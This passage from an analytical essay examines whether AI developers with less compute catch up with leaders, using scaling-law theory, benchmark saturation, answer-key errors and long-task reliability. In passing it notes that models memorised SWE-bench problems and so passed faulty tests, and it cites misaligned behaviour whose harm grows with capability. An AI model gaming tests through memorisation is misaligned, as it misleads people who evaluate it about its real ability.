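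In their last argument, Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal judge would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. The judge reads human text token by token and adds up the log of the ratio of the probabilities the two models gave each token. It stops once the total passes a threshold that keeps the chance of a wrong verdict at 5%. The expected number of tokens is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss between the models. The judge therefore needs more text as the gap shrinks, and the researchers conclude that the models become harder to tell apart.

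The formula is sound, but the numbers are less reassuring for followers than the conclusion. The judge needs about 13 tokens to tell the models apart at the peak of the gap, and about 44 in year 12, the length of a long sentence. Gundlach and colleagues allow for less perceptive judges by multiplying the count by a "slowdown" factor, and real readers would certainly need more tokens. But the test only measures how well the models predict typical human text. Gundlach and colleagues also note that a judge would need fewer tokens for text on a specialized subject.

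Average loss can also hide whether a model has a whole skill. Suppose one token in a thousand belongs to an arithmetic problem, and a model that can't calculate has a loss 3 nats higher on each of those tokens. Learning arithmetic would then lower its average loss by 0.003 nats, a twentieth of the gap in year 12. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give arithmetic as an example. Small differences in loss could therefore matter a great deal, especially in contests, where an opponent will look for situations the model handles badly.

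### Their check against data

Gundlach and colleagues checked their predictions against the May 2025 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests commercial models. They compared the best MMLU-Pro score overall with the best score among models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, and found that the gap had narrowed sharply.

However, this result tests a different claim from the one about training budgets. A buyer of cheap tokens rents a model instead of training one, possibly from a company with a lot of compute. Gundlach and colleagues model this case separately and predict much faster convergence. They assume the price of running a model of given quality falls ninefold a year, the slowest of several estimates, so a fixed budget pays for a model nine times as large each year. Because compute-optimal training uses compute in proportion to the square of model size, that larger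 model takes 81 times as much compute to train. The leader's effective compute grows only 14-fold a year, so the buyer can eventually afford to run the best model available, and the gap reaches zero instead of only approaching it.

For training budgets, the evidence, if anything, suggests that the gap is not closing. Gundlach and colleagues had no figures for training compute, so they used the number of parameters as a stand-in. Among models of a similar size, the gap to the best model looked constant or widening, though they call the data inconclusive. A widening gap would fit their theory, which puts the peak for models with 7 billion parameters around 2027 because, by their reckoning, such models were state of the art around 2023. But the largest gap they observed on MMLU-Pro came in 2023 and 2024, earlier than the theory predicts.

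Parameter counts are a poor guide to compute, since developers now often train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, or distill them from larger ones. Prices are not much better, because they also reflect competition between sellers. MMLU-Pro has a maximum score, so the gap was likely to narrow somewhat near the top whatever the cause. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a research brief that summarizes the work, calls the data suggestive but sparse. That seems fair for cheap access but too favorable for cheap training, where the theory has little empirical support so far.

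### Which measures converge

Fogelson and colleagues worked out which other measures behave like loss. They consider any measure that changes smoothly with compute and never falls as compute rises. They call it "meek" if the gap between two developers shrinks to zero whenever both developers' compute grows exponentially, however much faster the leader's grows, and "mighty" if it does not. Mighty measures include those where the gap settles at a constant size as well as those where it widens.

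Their first theorem is that every bounded measure is meek. Let *M* be the lowest level that performance never exceeds. Performance never falls as compute grows, and both developers' compute grows without end, so the performance of both approaches *M* and the difference between them goes to zero. Loss is a special case, since it can't fall below its floor. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the curve or the leader's rate of growth, but it needs shared progress to continue.

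As the last section mentioned, the dividing line for unbounded measures is *ln ln C*, and plotting performance against *ln ln C* helps to show why. With the growth rates of Gundlach and colleagues, the leader's lead along this axis is fixed at *ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92)*, or about 0.66. The performance gap is how much the curve rises over that distance. If the curve's slope falls to zero, so does the gap. If the slope settles at a positive value, the gap settles at about 0.66 times that value, and if the slope keeps rising, the gap keeps widening.

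L'Hôpital's rule completes the proof. If the performance measure is unbounded, the slope on this graph has the same limit as performance divided by *ln ln C*, so the gap closes exactly when performance grows more slowly than *ln ln C*. The theorem assumes that the slope eventually only rises or only falls, which rules out curves that alternate forever between flat and steep stretches.

Followers can close the gap much more easily when the ratio of the leader's compute to theirs stays fixed. The gap then closes whenever the gain from multiplying compute by a given factor tends to zero as compute grows. Many curves meet this condition but not the stricter one.

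Suppose, for example, that capability is the square root of *ln C*, where *C* is compute. Capability then has no upper limit, but each tenfold increase in compute adds less than the last. If the follower starts with 10^20 operations and the leader always has ten times as much, the gap starts at 0.168 units and shrinks towards zero as both grow 3.92-fold a year. Now suppose that the two start level and both still grow 3.92-fold a year, but the leader's rising spending multiplies its compute by a further 3.57 each year. The gap is 1.4 units after 20 years and 4.1 after a century. The logarithm of compute rises at a steady rate for each developer, but faster for the leader, so the gap between their square roots eventually grows as the square root of time.

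| How performance grows with effective compute | Gap at a fixed compute ratio | Gap if the leader's compute grows faster |
|---|---|---|
| Towards a ceiling | Closes | Widens, then closes |
| *ln ln C* | Closes | Settles at a constant size |
| Square root of *ln C* | Closes | Widens |
| *ln C* | Constant | Widens |
| Square root of *C* | Widens | Widens |

Anyone who argues that followers will catch up because returns are diminishing therefore also has to say what happens to the compute ratio. That ratio can change whether followers catch up on a measure without a ceiling, but not on a measure with one.

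Fogelson and colleagues also proved that measures divide into meek and mighty in the same way if both developers' compute grows as a power of time, such as the square or the cube, instead of exponentially. Convergence then takes longer, because the gap goes through the same stages as a function of the logarithm of time instead of time itself.

### How long is the long run?

A theorem about limits can show that the gap closes without showing how quickly. If capability grows as the square root of *ln C*, a fixed ratio of 10 between leader and follower still leaves half the original gap after a century. The gap does shrink toward zero, but too slowly to help a follower who needs to compete this decade.

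Fogelson and colleagues warn that even a bounded measure usually shows a gap that rises before it falls. They illustrate this with data from METR, an organization that tests AI models' time horizons, meaning how long a task they can complete. They assume that a leader and a follower were level when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and that both have since followed METR's earlier estimate that time horizons double every seven months, with the follower moving along that trend at 55% of the leader's speed.

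With the constants published by Fogelson and colleagues, the gap in the success rate on four-minute tasks peaked at about 10 percentage points around the start of 2025. On one-hour tasks, it peaks at about 34 points in the second half of 2026 and stays above 10 points until 2030. On four-hour tasks, it peaks at about 47 points around the start of 2028. They call these stylized estimates, not forecasts. Each success rate has a ceiling of 100%, so each gap must close, but the gaps on harder tasks are larger and peak later. At a given date, a follower may have nearly caught up on easy tasks while falling further behind on hard ones.

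No one knows exactly where the floor for loss lies, either. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured dozens of public models on web text from August 2026. No model has reached the floor, so they extrapolated and put it between 0.26 and 0.33 nats per byte. Loss fell with model size at quite different rates across model families, with exponents from 0.16 to 0.31. One can measure the loss gap between two models without knowing the floor, but forecasting when the gap will become negligible requires both the floor and the exponent.

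*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) points out that, under the Chinchilla formula, irreducible loss dominates at very large compute budgets, and every way of dividing compute between model size and data becomes about equally good. A leader would then gain little from dividing its compute carefully or from adding more. But this follows only if the formula still holds at that scale, and the paper lists several rival formulas that also have support.

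### Training on data that changes

The argument about loss assumes that both developers are learning to predict the same fixed body of text. In their abstract, Gundlach and colleagues restrict the claim to a "fixed-distribution next-token objective". They attribute convergence to the limited number of abilities needed to predict human text. Larger models master increasingly rare ones, so each further increase in size improves prediction less.

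Developers now also train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds, so the data it learns from changes as it improves. They also use synthetic data, which models generate. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their result holds in these cases, because a system that learns from its own attempts is no longer limited to imitating people.

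Evidence from simple games suggests that returns to compute can stay logarithmic over a wide range. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained agents in two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They had every pair of agents play the same set of levels, counted the higher score as a win, and converted the results to Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. Elo rose by about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for every tenfold increase in compute. A leader with ten times the follower's compute would therefore win about four levels in five, at any scale where this trend holds.

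Zheng and colleagues fitted the line to smaller runs and tested it on larger ones. At 10^18 operations, scores were 41 points below the prediction in one game and 45 points above it in the other. At 10^19, they were about 80 points below in both. This shortfall might be the start of a plateau, but the researchers also predicted the best model size for the largest runs instead of searching for it, which probably lowered performance. They also found that a smaller model could beat a larger one at some intermediate budgets in Craftax, because agents stopped using one skill as they learned another. They doubt that one scaling law fits all reinforcement learning.

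Researchers disagree about the shape of the curve for language models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped law with a ceiling, under which the gap at a fixed compute ratio eventually closes. Other researchers use a logarithmic law, under which it never closes. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the two laws and found that both fit the data almost perfectly. Both laws also predicted mathematics scores well at up to twice the compute of the fitted runs, with more variation on coding and planning. The plateau usually appears only at far more compute than most developers use for reinforcement learning, so the available data are not enough to determine whether the gap will close.

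Two developers may have different ceilings. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* separates choices that speed up learning from choices that raise the final level, and shows how a slow run with a high ceiling can overtake a fast run with a low one. The starting model also matters. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a much larger model needed only a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute to match a smaller one, and then surpassed it. If the leader's ceiling is higher, more compute will not close the gap, which will approach the difference between the two ceilings.

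*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple, 2026) measured a ceiling of this kind directly. The researchers generated 458,752 practice tasks in 64 artificial apps, such as shops and messaging services, and trained 849 models on different selections of them. Scores levelled off as the number of tasks grew, but the ceiling was higher when the tasks were more varied. Models that practised in eight apps stopped improving well below those that practised in 64, and richer databases behind the apps also raised the ceiling. When the researchers predicted the results of the largest runs from the number of tasks alone, their average error was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Taking variety into account reduced it to 0.03.

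Szot and colleagues tested their law on only one way of generating tasks, and their models learned by imitating a stronger model's recorded solutions. In that setting, a follower with a narrow set of apps would stay behind however much compute it had. It could still catch up by buying or generating more varied practice, which takes money and engineering as well as chips.

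## Where has a ceiling let followers catch up?

Followers seem to have caught up on many real tasks whose scores have a maximum, as the theory of bounded measures predicts. But scores level off for different reasons, and a follower with the same score as the leader does not always have the same ability.

A benchmark has a test ceiling when the best models answer nearly every question, or when errors in the answer key stop a correct model from scoring higher. A technical ceiling, like the irreducible loss of a language model, is set by the information in the inputs. A practical ceiling is the point in a given use beyond which accuracy can still improve but nobody benefits. Pilz and colleagues distinguish technical from practical ceilings. Test ceilings need separate treatment, because models with nearly the same score at the ceiling can differ in ability by any amount.

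### Digits and faces

Reading handwritten digits is the oldest clear case. Pilz and colleagues consider the problem effectively solved since the early 2000s, when classifiers passed 99% accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of scanned digits. Followers then needed almost no compute to catch up, and a student can now train a classifier that accurate on a laptop in minutes. Some of the digits that the best classifiers still misread are so badly written that people disagree about them. The practical and technical ceilings are therefore close together, and the gap between leaders and followers has closed permanently.

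Face recognition is a less clear example. Pilz and colleagues cite tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which the error rate on visa photographs was one in 1,000. Someone unlocking a phone would hardly notice one failure in a thousand. An airport that checks 100,000 travelers a day would have about 100 failures to sort out by hand, and would gain from a system ten times as accurate. The practical ceiling depends on the customer, so a follower can catch up in one market while customers in another still pay for the leader's extra accuracy.

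The other examples from Pilz and colleagues also depend on a narrow use. A device that obeys a fixed list of voice commands does not improve when its model gets better at rare words. A content filter built on a weak language model may already catch most harmful phrases. A small developer can match a large one in such products, but a company that uses a cheap model in its remote control may still want the best one for its call center.

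### When the data have no more to teach

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness and colleagues, 2017) is the main source for the idea of a technical ceiling. The researchers trained models on growing amounts of data in translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. They describe a curve with three regions. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing. In their image tests, this lasted until the model had seen about 25 pictures of each kind of object. Error then falls over a long stretch as a power of the amount of data. Finally, the curve flattens at an error that no further data can remove.

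Some of that remaining error, called Bayes error, comes from randomness in the task itself, and some comes from mislabeled examples. If one in 50 test labels is wrong, a perfect classifier scores about 98%.

Hestness and colleagues confirmed this floor only in toy problems. None of their real applications reached it, although the experiments took about 50 years of chip time. Two years later, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) still placed most large-scale applications in the middle stretch, and had to estimate the floors from expert opinion and earlier studies. Language models have not reached their floor for text either.

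The 2017 experiments did find a different kind of plateau in real tasks, caused by the size of the model. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving after about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million after about 860 hours. A model with 87 million parameters stayed near the trend on much larger datasets. A developer that can afford only a small model may think it has reached the limit of the task, while a richer rival continues to improve. Unlike a shared floor, which closes the gap between developers, this plateau widens it.

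The two are hard to tell apart. Hestness and colleagues suggest comparing models with people who see the same data. If people do better, the models have not reached the floor. The comparison is less useful once models outperform people, because we then know only that the floor is below the human error rate.

Protein structure prediction may be an example of a technical ceiling, because laboratory measurements have errors of their own and no predictor can match them perfectly. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the three-dimensional shapes of many proteins from their chemical sequences with accuracy close to that of laboratory methods. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small team of academics came fairly close to reproducing the system within seven months, although little information about it was public.

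However, cheap compute explains this case at least as well as a ceiling does. Pilz and colleagues put the training compute of a 2020 AlphaFold model at about 10^20 operations, a thousandth of GPT-3's that year. At that scale, a university group can afford a full training run, and the main obstacle is working out the method. The academics also only came close to AlphaFold 2, as one would expect of a fast follower whether or not a ceiling was near.

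### Benchmarks that filled up

Most claims that followers have caught up in language models come from benchmarks. GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, were two of the first on which scores approached the maximum. OpenAI reported 92% on GSM8K and 86.4% on MMLU for GPT-4 in March 2023. About 16 months later, in July 2024, Meta reported 95.1% on GSM8K for the open-weight Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 88.5% on MMLU for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, about 21 months after GPT-4.

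DeepSeek also used less compute. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to Pilz and colleagues. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, a later model built on DeepSeek-V3, so V3 took less than half of GPT-4's total. These lags are rough, because each company ran its own tests and prompts, and a difference of a few points in a score can move the date of a tie by months.

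Scores on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, approached the maximum faster. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 and scored 97.3%. R1 may have taken a tenth of o1's training compute, but Epoch AI calls its figure for o1 a speculative guess. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and used little compute for the later stages of training.

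R1 had much more room to improve on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it scored 71.5%. Epoch AI also looked at smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Distillation seemed to reduce the pre-training compute needed for a given score by several times on GPQA Diamond, but by several orders of magnitude on MATH. Much of the apparent saving on MATH probably arose because even a weak model gets most of the questions right, since it is hard to see why distillation would be so much more efficient in mathematics than in science.

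### The 2026 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading maths contest for school students, has six problems worth seven points each, so the maximum score is 42. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together solved four problems and scored 28 points, which Google DeepMind (2025) counted as silver-medal standard. In 2025, models from Google and OpenAI reached gold standard. In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, each claimed full marks. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

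Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social network RedNote, said it had submitted its model's solutions to the IMO's organizers for grading, with no human help during the test. It also claimed the first perfect score by a language model under the contest's official judging. Both the submission and the official score rest on the company's own account. Huawei announced a perfect score for its system, Celia, but The Standard's report includes no comparable statement from Huawei about grading. The official scoreboard confirms only the human contestants' results.

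The same question had caused a dispute the year before. Google DeepMind said that IMO coordinators had officially graded and certified its 2025 solutions by the criteria they use for students. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that OpenAI had not entered and had evaluated its own model on the published problems. One of the contest's graders objected in *IMO 2025* (2025) that any claim of official grading was a misrepresentation at best. The grader argued that asking individual coordinators to check a proof is very different from grading through channels that all the officials have endorsed. A company's statement that the organizers graded its work could therefore describe either procedure.

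The contest can no longer rank the best models, regardless of who grades the proofs. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to four models and reported 42 points for each. Three were from American developers and the fourth, Kimi K3, was from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This was an informal test that Das posted on LinkedIn, but if his results are right, Moonshot had caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic on this measure. That same month, Kimi K3 scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%.

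Some of the perfect scores also came from models with additional software built around them. Xiaohongshu's software used a branch of its model to generate proofs repeatedly, with tools to check and improve them, according to DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026). Such software lets a developer use more compute on each problem, which can make up for a weaker model when the test has only six problems and a generous time limit.

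A gold medal is a lower ceiling than a perfect score. Cline, a company that makes a coding assistant, ran eight models on the 2026 IMO problems and had the proofs graded blind. In Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30, one point above the cutoff for gold, at about a 140th of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It reached the gold standard that the leading models had reached a year earlier, but was still 12 points short of full marks. The comparison between years is loose because the exam's difficulty and composition change a great deal each year, according to *IMO 2025*.

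### Errors in the answer key

Benchmark scores can also level off well below 100% because some questions are faulty. If a share *f* of the questions have faulty answers or faulty checks, a model that would solve a share *q* of sound questions scores about *(1 − f) × q*. With 16% of the questions faulty, a leader that can solve 98% of sound questions scores 82%, and a follower that can solve 90% scores 76%. The faults shrink the gap only slightly, from eight points to under seven. The cap on scores is more misleading. No model can pass 84%, so as followers join the leader near that figure, they all seem to have reached a limit in the skill itself.

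The 16% figure is close to what OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs that developers used for years to compare coding models. Its February 2026 audit, which The Decoder and Epoch AI describe, examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%), or 16.4% of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions. The true share may be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the problems that models usually solved. A faulty test doesn't reject every correct solution, so 84% is only a rough estimate of the highest honest score.

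The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembers the accepted repair can pass even a faulty test, because the test was written around that repair. Scores well above the honest maximum are therefore a sign of memorization, and a follower could reach them without getting better at repairing software. In September 2026, Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

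FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, also had errors, which affected 42% of its problems. Epoch published a corrected version in June 2026 that reduced Tier 4, the hardest part, from 50 problems to 43. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, solving all but one of the problems. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that month that Astra had since solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated 14 months after its launch, though it was written to resist AI for years.

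The two scores come from different versions of the test, but corrections to a few dozen problems cannot explain a rise of more than 90 points. The corrections matter more near the top, because an uncorrected answer key would have kept the strongest models below 100% and given weaker ones time to catch up.

Something similar may have happened on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of the puzzle tests run by the nonprofit ARC Prize. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. Between June and November 2026, ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored exactly 98.5%, and none scored higher. Models of different sizes and dates would be unlikely to get the same score if their failures were random. A few ambiguous or faulty puzzles would produce this pattern, and so would a few sound puzzles that none of the models can solve.

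### What a harder test reveals

Giving both developers' models a harder test of the same skill is the best way to find out what kind of ceiling a follower has reached. If the models had only reached the old test's maximum score, the gap reappears. If both models have extracted all the information in their inputs, no harder test of the same prediction can separate them, because any model would make their remaining errors. Only new information, such as sharper images or cleaner labels, would let either improve. If the ceiling is practical, the gap may reappear in the scores, but customers won't pay for the difference.

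One example is the set of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which are retrained versions of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5 in several sizes. Epoch AI lists their scores on MATH, GPQA Diamond and the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a harder mathematics contest for strong school students.

| Model | Parameters active per token (billions) | MATH (%) | AIME (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
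|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 97.3 | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 | 94.3 | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 | 93.9 | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 | 92.8 | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 | 83.9 | 28.9 | 33.8 |

The 7B model is less than five points behind R1 on MATH but 24 points behind on AIME, which tests the same kind of problem-solving. On the log-odds scale that Mertens and colleagues used, the gap is 1.03 on MATH, 1.15 on AIME and 0.96 on GPQA Diamond. The difference in ability was about as large on the easy test as on the hard ones, but it looks small on MATH because percentage scores compress differences near the top of the scale.

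The three generations of ARC-AGI allow the same comparison between developers. ARC-AGI-2 uses harder grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 replaces them with small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize lists these results for models from September to November 2026.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6 | September 2 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
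| xAI Grok 4.7 | September 21 | 90.2 | 61.4 | 10.05 |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | October 13 | 98.5 | 91.3 | 97.46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 17 | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.81 |
| Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.55 |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.72 |

DeepSeek's open-weight model trails GPT-6 by four points on ARC-AGI-1, 17 on ARC-AGI-2 and 94 on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines, a young American company, shows the same pattern. On ARC-AGI-1 alone, the followers appear to have almost caught up. Google came within three points of OpenAI on ARC-AGI-3 in about six weeks, and Anthropic did so in about ten. Compute is not the only difference between the two groups, since xAI is among the largest buyers of AI chips and still scored only 10%.

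Some of the 94-point gap may come from the software around the models. On September 3, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: 62.7% on its standard setup for like-for-like comparisons, and 99.9% on a setup with OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory of the game. The 99.95% in the table matches the second score. If DeepSeek's model ran on the standard setup, the like-for-like gap is about 57 points. Better software might raise DeepSeek's score too, and building it would mainly take engineering work.

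DeepSeek's lag in time looks quite different from its gap in score. GPT-5.6 was the first model in the list to beat DeepSeek's 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, scoring 7.78% on July 9, so DeepSeek was little more than three months behind at that level. On ARC-AGI-2, Claude Fable 5 had already passed DeepSeek's 78.1% by June 9, so the lag there is at least four months. The gap on ARC-AGI-3 is so large because the leaders went from under 8% to nearly 100% in eight weeks. How long a follower needs for the same climb is still unknown.

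A harder test can't separate the leader from its followers if they all score near zero, just as an easier test can't if they all score near the maximum. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%, so no two models could be more than about half a point apart. FrontierMath's Tier 4 had the same problem at launch, when the best score amounted to two or three problems. It is also debatable whether a harder test measures the same skill as the easier one, especially for ARC-AGI-3, which requires a model to explore as well as reason. The step from MATH to AIME is better evidence, because both consist of contest problems with definite answers and the same models took both.

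## Can two models score alike and still be far apart?

Two models can score within four points of each other even though one fails almost four times as often. When both models score near 100%, their scores can't differ much even if their abilities do, as with DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled 7B version on MATH. Scores can converge while the gap in ability stays exactly the same, as a short calculation shows.

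The odds of success are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so a model that scores 80% has odds of 4. Suppose the leader's odds are always four times the follower's.

| Follower's score (%) | Follower's odds | Leader's odds | Leader's score (%) | Gap (points) | Follower's failures per leader's failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 1 | 50 | 30 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 1 | 4 | 80 | 30 | 2.5 |
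| 80 | 4 | 16 | 94 | 14 | 3.4 |
| 95 | 19 | 76 | 98.7 | 3.7 | 3.85 |

The gap also narrows at the bottom of the scale. If the follower scores 1%, the leader scores just under 4%. The gap is widest, at 33 points, when the follower scores 33% and the leader 67%. On a benchmark where scores start near zero and later approach 100%, the follower will therefore seem to fall behind and then catch up, even though its ability relative to the leader never changes.

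Fourfold odds are a large advantage. Mertens and colleagues found that ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro by 2.2. At that rate, a leader would need about 57 times the follower's compute to have four times the follower's odds.

### Nines of reliability

The table's last column gives the follower's failures for each failure by the leader, and it approaches four as scores rise. When failures are rare, the odds of success are almost equal to one divided by the error rate, so the gap is easier to see in error rates than in scores. Engineers often express reliability as a number of nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three. For an error rate *ε*, the number of nines is *log₁₀(1/ε)*, which, unlike percent correct, has no maximum.

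Fogelson and colleagues show how nines depend on compute. Suppose that an answer is *T* tokens long and that the model must get every token right. If its reducible loss is *L*, it gets a typical token right with probability of about *e^(−L)*, and all of them with probability *e^(−LT)*. When *LT* is small, the error rate is roughly *LT*. Since reducible loss falls as *A × C^(−α)*,

*log(1/ε) ≈ α log C − log(AT)*

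The number of nines therefore grows linearly with the logarithm of compute. A longer answer lowers the line but does not change its slope. The same formula explains why benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

Error falls slowly as compute grows. Halving it takes *2^(1/α)* times as much compute, which is roughly 90 times at the Chinchilla exponent of 0.155 and about 49 times at the corrected exponent of 0.178. Adding a nine, which means cutting the error tenfold, would take about 2.8 million times as much compute at the first exponent and 400,000 times at the second. At the 0.155 exponent, a leader with ten times the follower's compute would make 30% fewer errors at every level of performance. That is a lead of three points when the follower's error rate is 10% and 0.3 points when it is 1%. Measured in nines, the lead is always 0.155.

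Measured benchmark scores improve faster than this. By the MMLU-Pro estimate of Mertens and colleagues, halving a low error rate takes about 7.5 times the compute, or 30 times with their flatter slope for large models. One likely reason is that the derivation equates errors on test questions with errors on ordinary text. The skills a benchmark tests may make up a very small part of average loss and improve at a different rate. The evidence therefore supports the straight line better than the figure of 90.

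Differences between highly accurate models are also hard to measure. On average, a model with 99% accuracy misses five questions on a 500-question test, and a model with 99.9% accuracy misses one question every two times it takes the test. Errors in the answer key can hide this difference entirely.

Whether the extra nines matter depends on how much harm a failure does. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of misaligned behavior, actions that go against what a model's developer or user intended. If such behavior becomes rarer but each instance does more harm because models are more capable, expected harm can still grow without limit. Suppose the error rate falls by 19% a year, as loss does on a constant budget, and the harm from each failure grows by 50%. Expected harm then grows by 21% a year. At a fixed compute ratio, the difference in expected harm between the leader's model and the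 follower's grows at the same rate, even as the difference in error rates shrinks.

### Small errors over long tasks

The clearest reason to value small gains in accuracy near 100% is that errors compound over long jobs. Suppose a follower gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and a leader 99.9%. If every step must succeed, as in the multi-step jobs that Gundlach and colleagues modeled, each model's chance of finishing is its accuracy per step raised to the number of steps.

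| Steps in the task | Follower succeeds (%) | Leader succeeds (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0 | 99.9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 90.4 | 99.0 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 37 | 90 | 54 |
| 250 | 8 | 78 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 37 | 37 |
| 5,000 | about 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The two models score about the same on single steps and on 5,000-step tasks, where both fail nearly every time. Their scores differ clearly only on tasks of intermediate length.

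The length of task that each model can complete gives a clearer comparison. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive it by setting the chance of success, *p^H*, equal to a chosen rate *s* and solving for the number of steps *H*:

*H = ln s / ln p*

At a 50% success rate, the follower's horizon is about 69 steps and the leader's is about 693. When *p* is close to 1, the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step. A leader with a tenth of the follower's error rate therefore has about ten times the horizon, whether the follower gets 99% or 99.999% of steps right.

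The formula also allows steady progress on long tasks alongside diminishing returns on short ones. For a model's horizon to double from one step to 2, 4, 8 and then 16, its accuracy per step must rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and then 96%, so each doubling takes a smaller gain in accuracy than the last.

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that takes almost no reasoning. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The models came from two open-weight families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, and had between 4 and 32 billion parameters. On the first turn, all but the two smallest scored alike, with nearly perfect accuracy, but even the best had less than a 50% chance of still being error-free by turn 15. Within each family,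 the larger models went much longer without an error than the smaller ones.

The same researchers gave leading commercial models of 2025 a long list of words at once and searched for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The longest was 2,176 words for OpenAI's GPT-5, 432 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula, their accuracies per step are about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8%. GPT-5's horizon is five times as long as Claude's, although a test of single additions would need many thousands of questions to separate the two models. Adding numbers is an artificial task, and Sinha and colleagues consider improvement on it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

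### When a model can repair its mistakes

For the formula, Sinha and colleagues assume that each step has the same chance of success, independent of the others, and that a single error ruins the task. They make these assumptions only to illustrate the effect.

The first assumption failed in their own experiment, where accuracy fell as the conversation grew longer. To find out why, they edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model made new ones. Models with over 200 billion parameters handled long, correct records well but got worse when the record contained mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

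Relaxing the second assumption can change how two developers compare. If a model detects and repairs a share *r* of its errors, a share *ε × (1 − r)* of its steps leaves an unrepaired error. A follower that gets 99% of steps right and repairs 90% of its errors has a horizon of 693 steps, the same as a leader that gets 99.9% right and repairs none. Two models with 99% accuracy per step can have horizons of 138 and 1,386 steps if the first repairs half its errors and the second repairs 95%.

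A model that makes fewer errors is not necessarily better at fixing them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a comparison of three models in which GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, fixed 26.8% of its own errors, while the strongest model, with 94% accuracy, fixed 16.7%. After repair, about 25% of GPT-3.5's answers were still wrong, against 5% of the strongest model's. Repair narrowed the gap only modestly, from 5.7 times the strongest model's error rate to 5 times.

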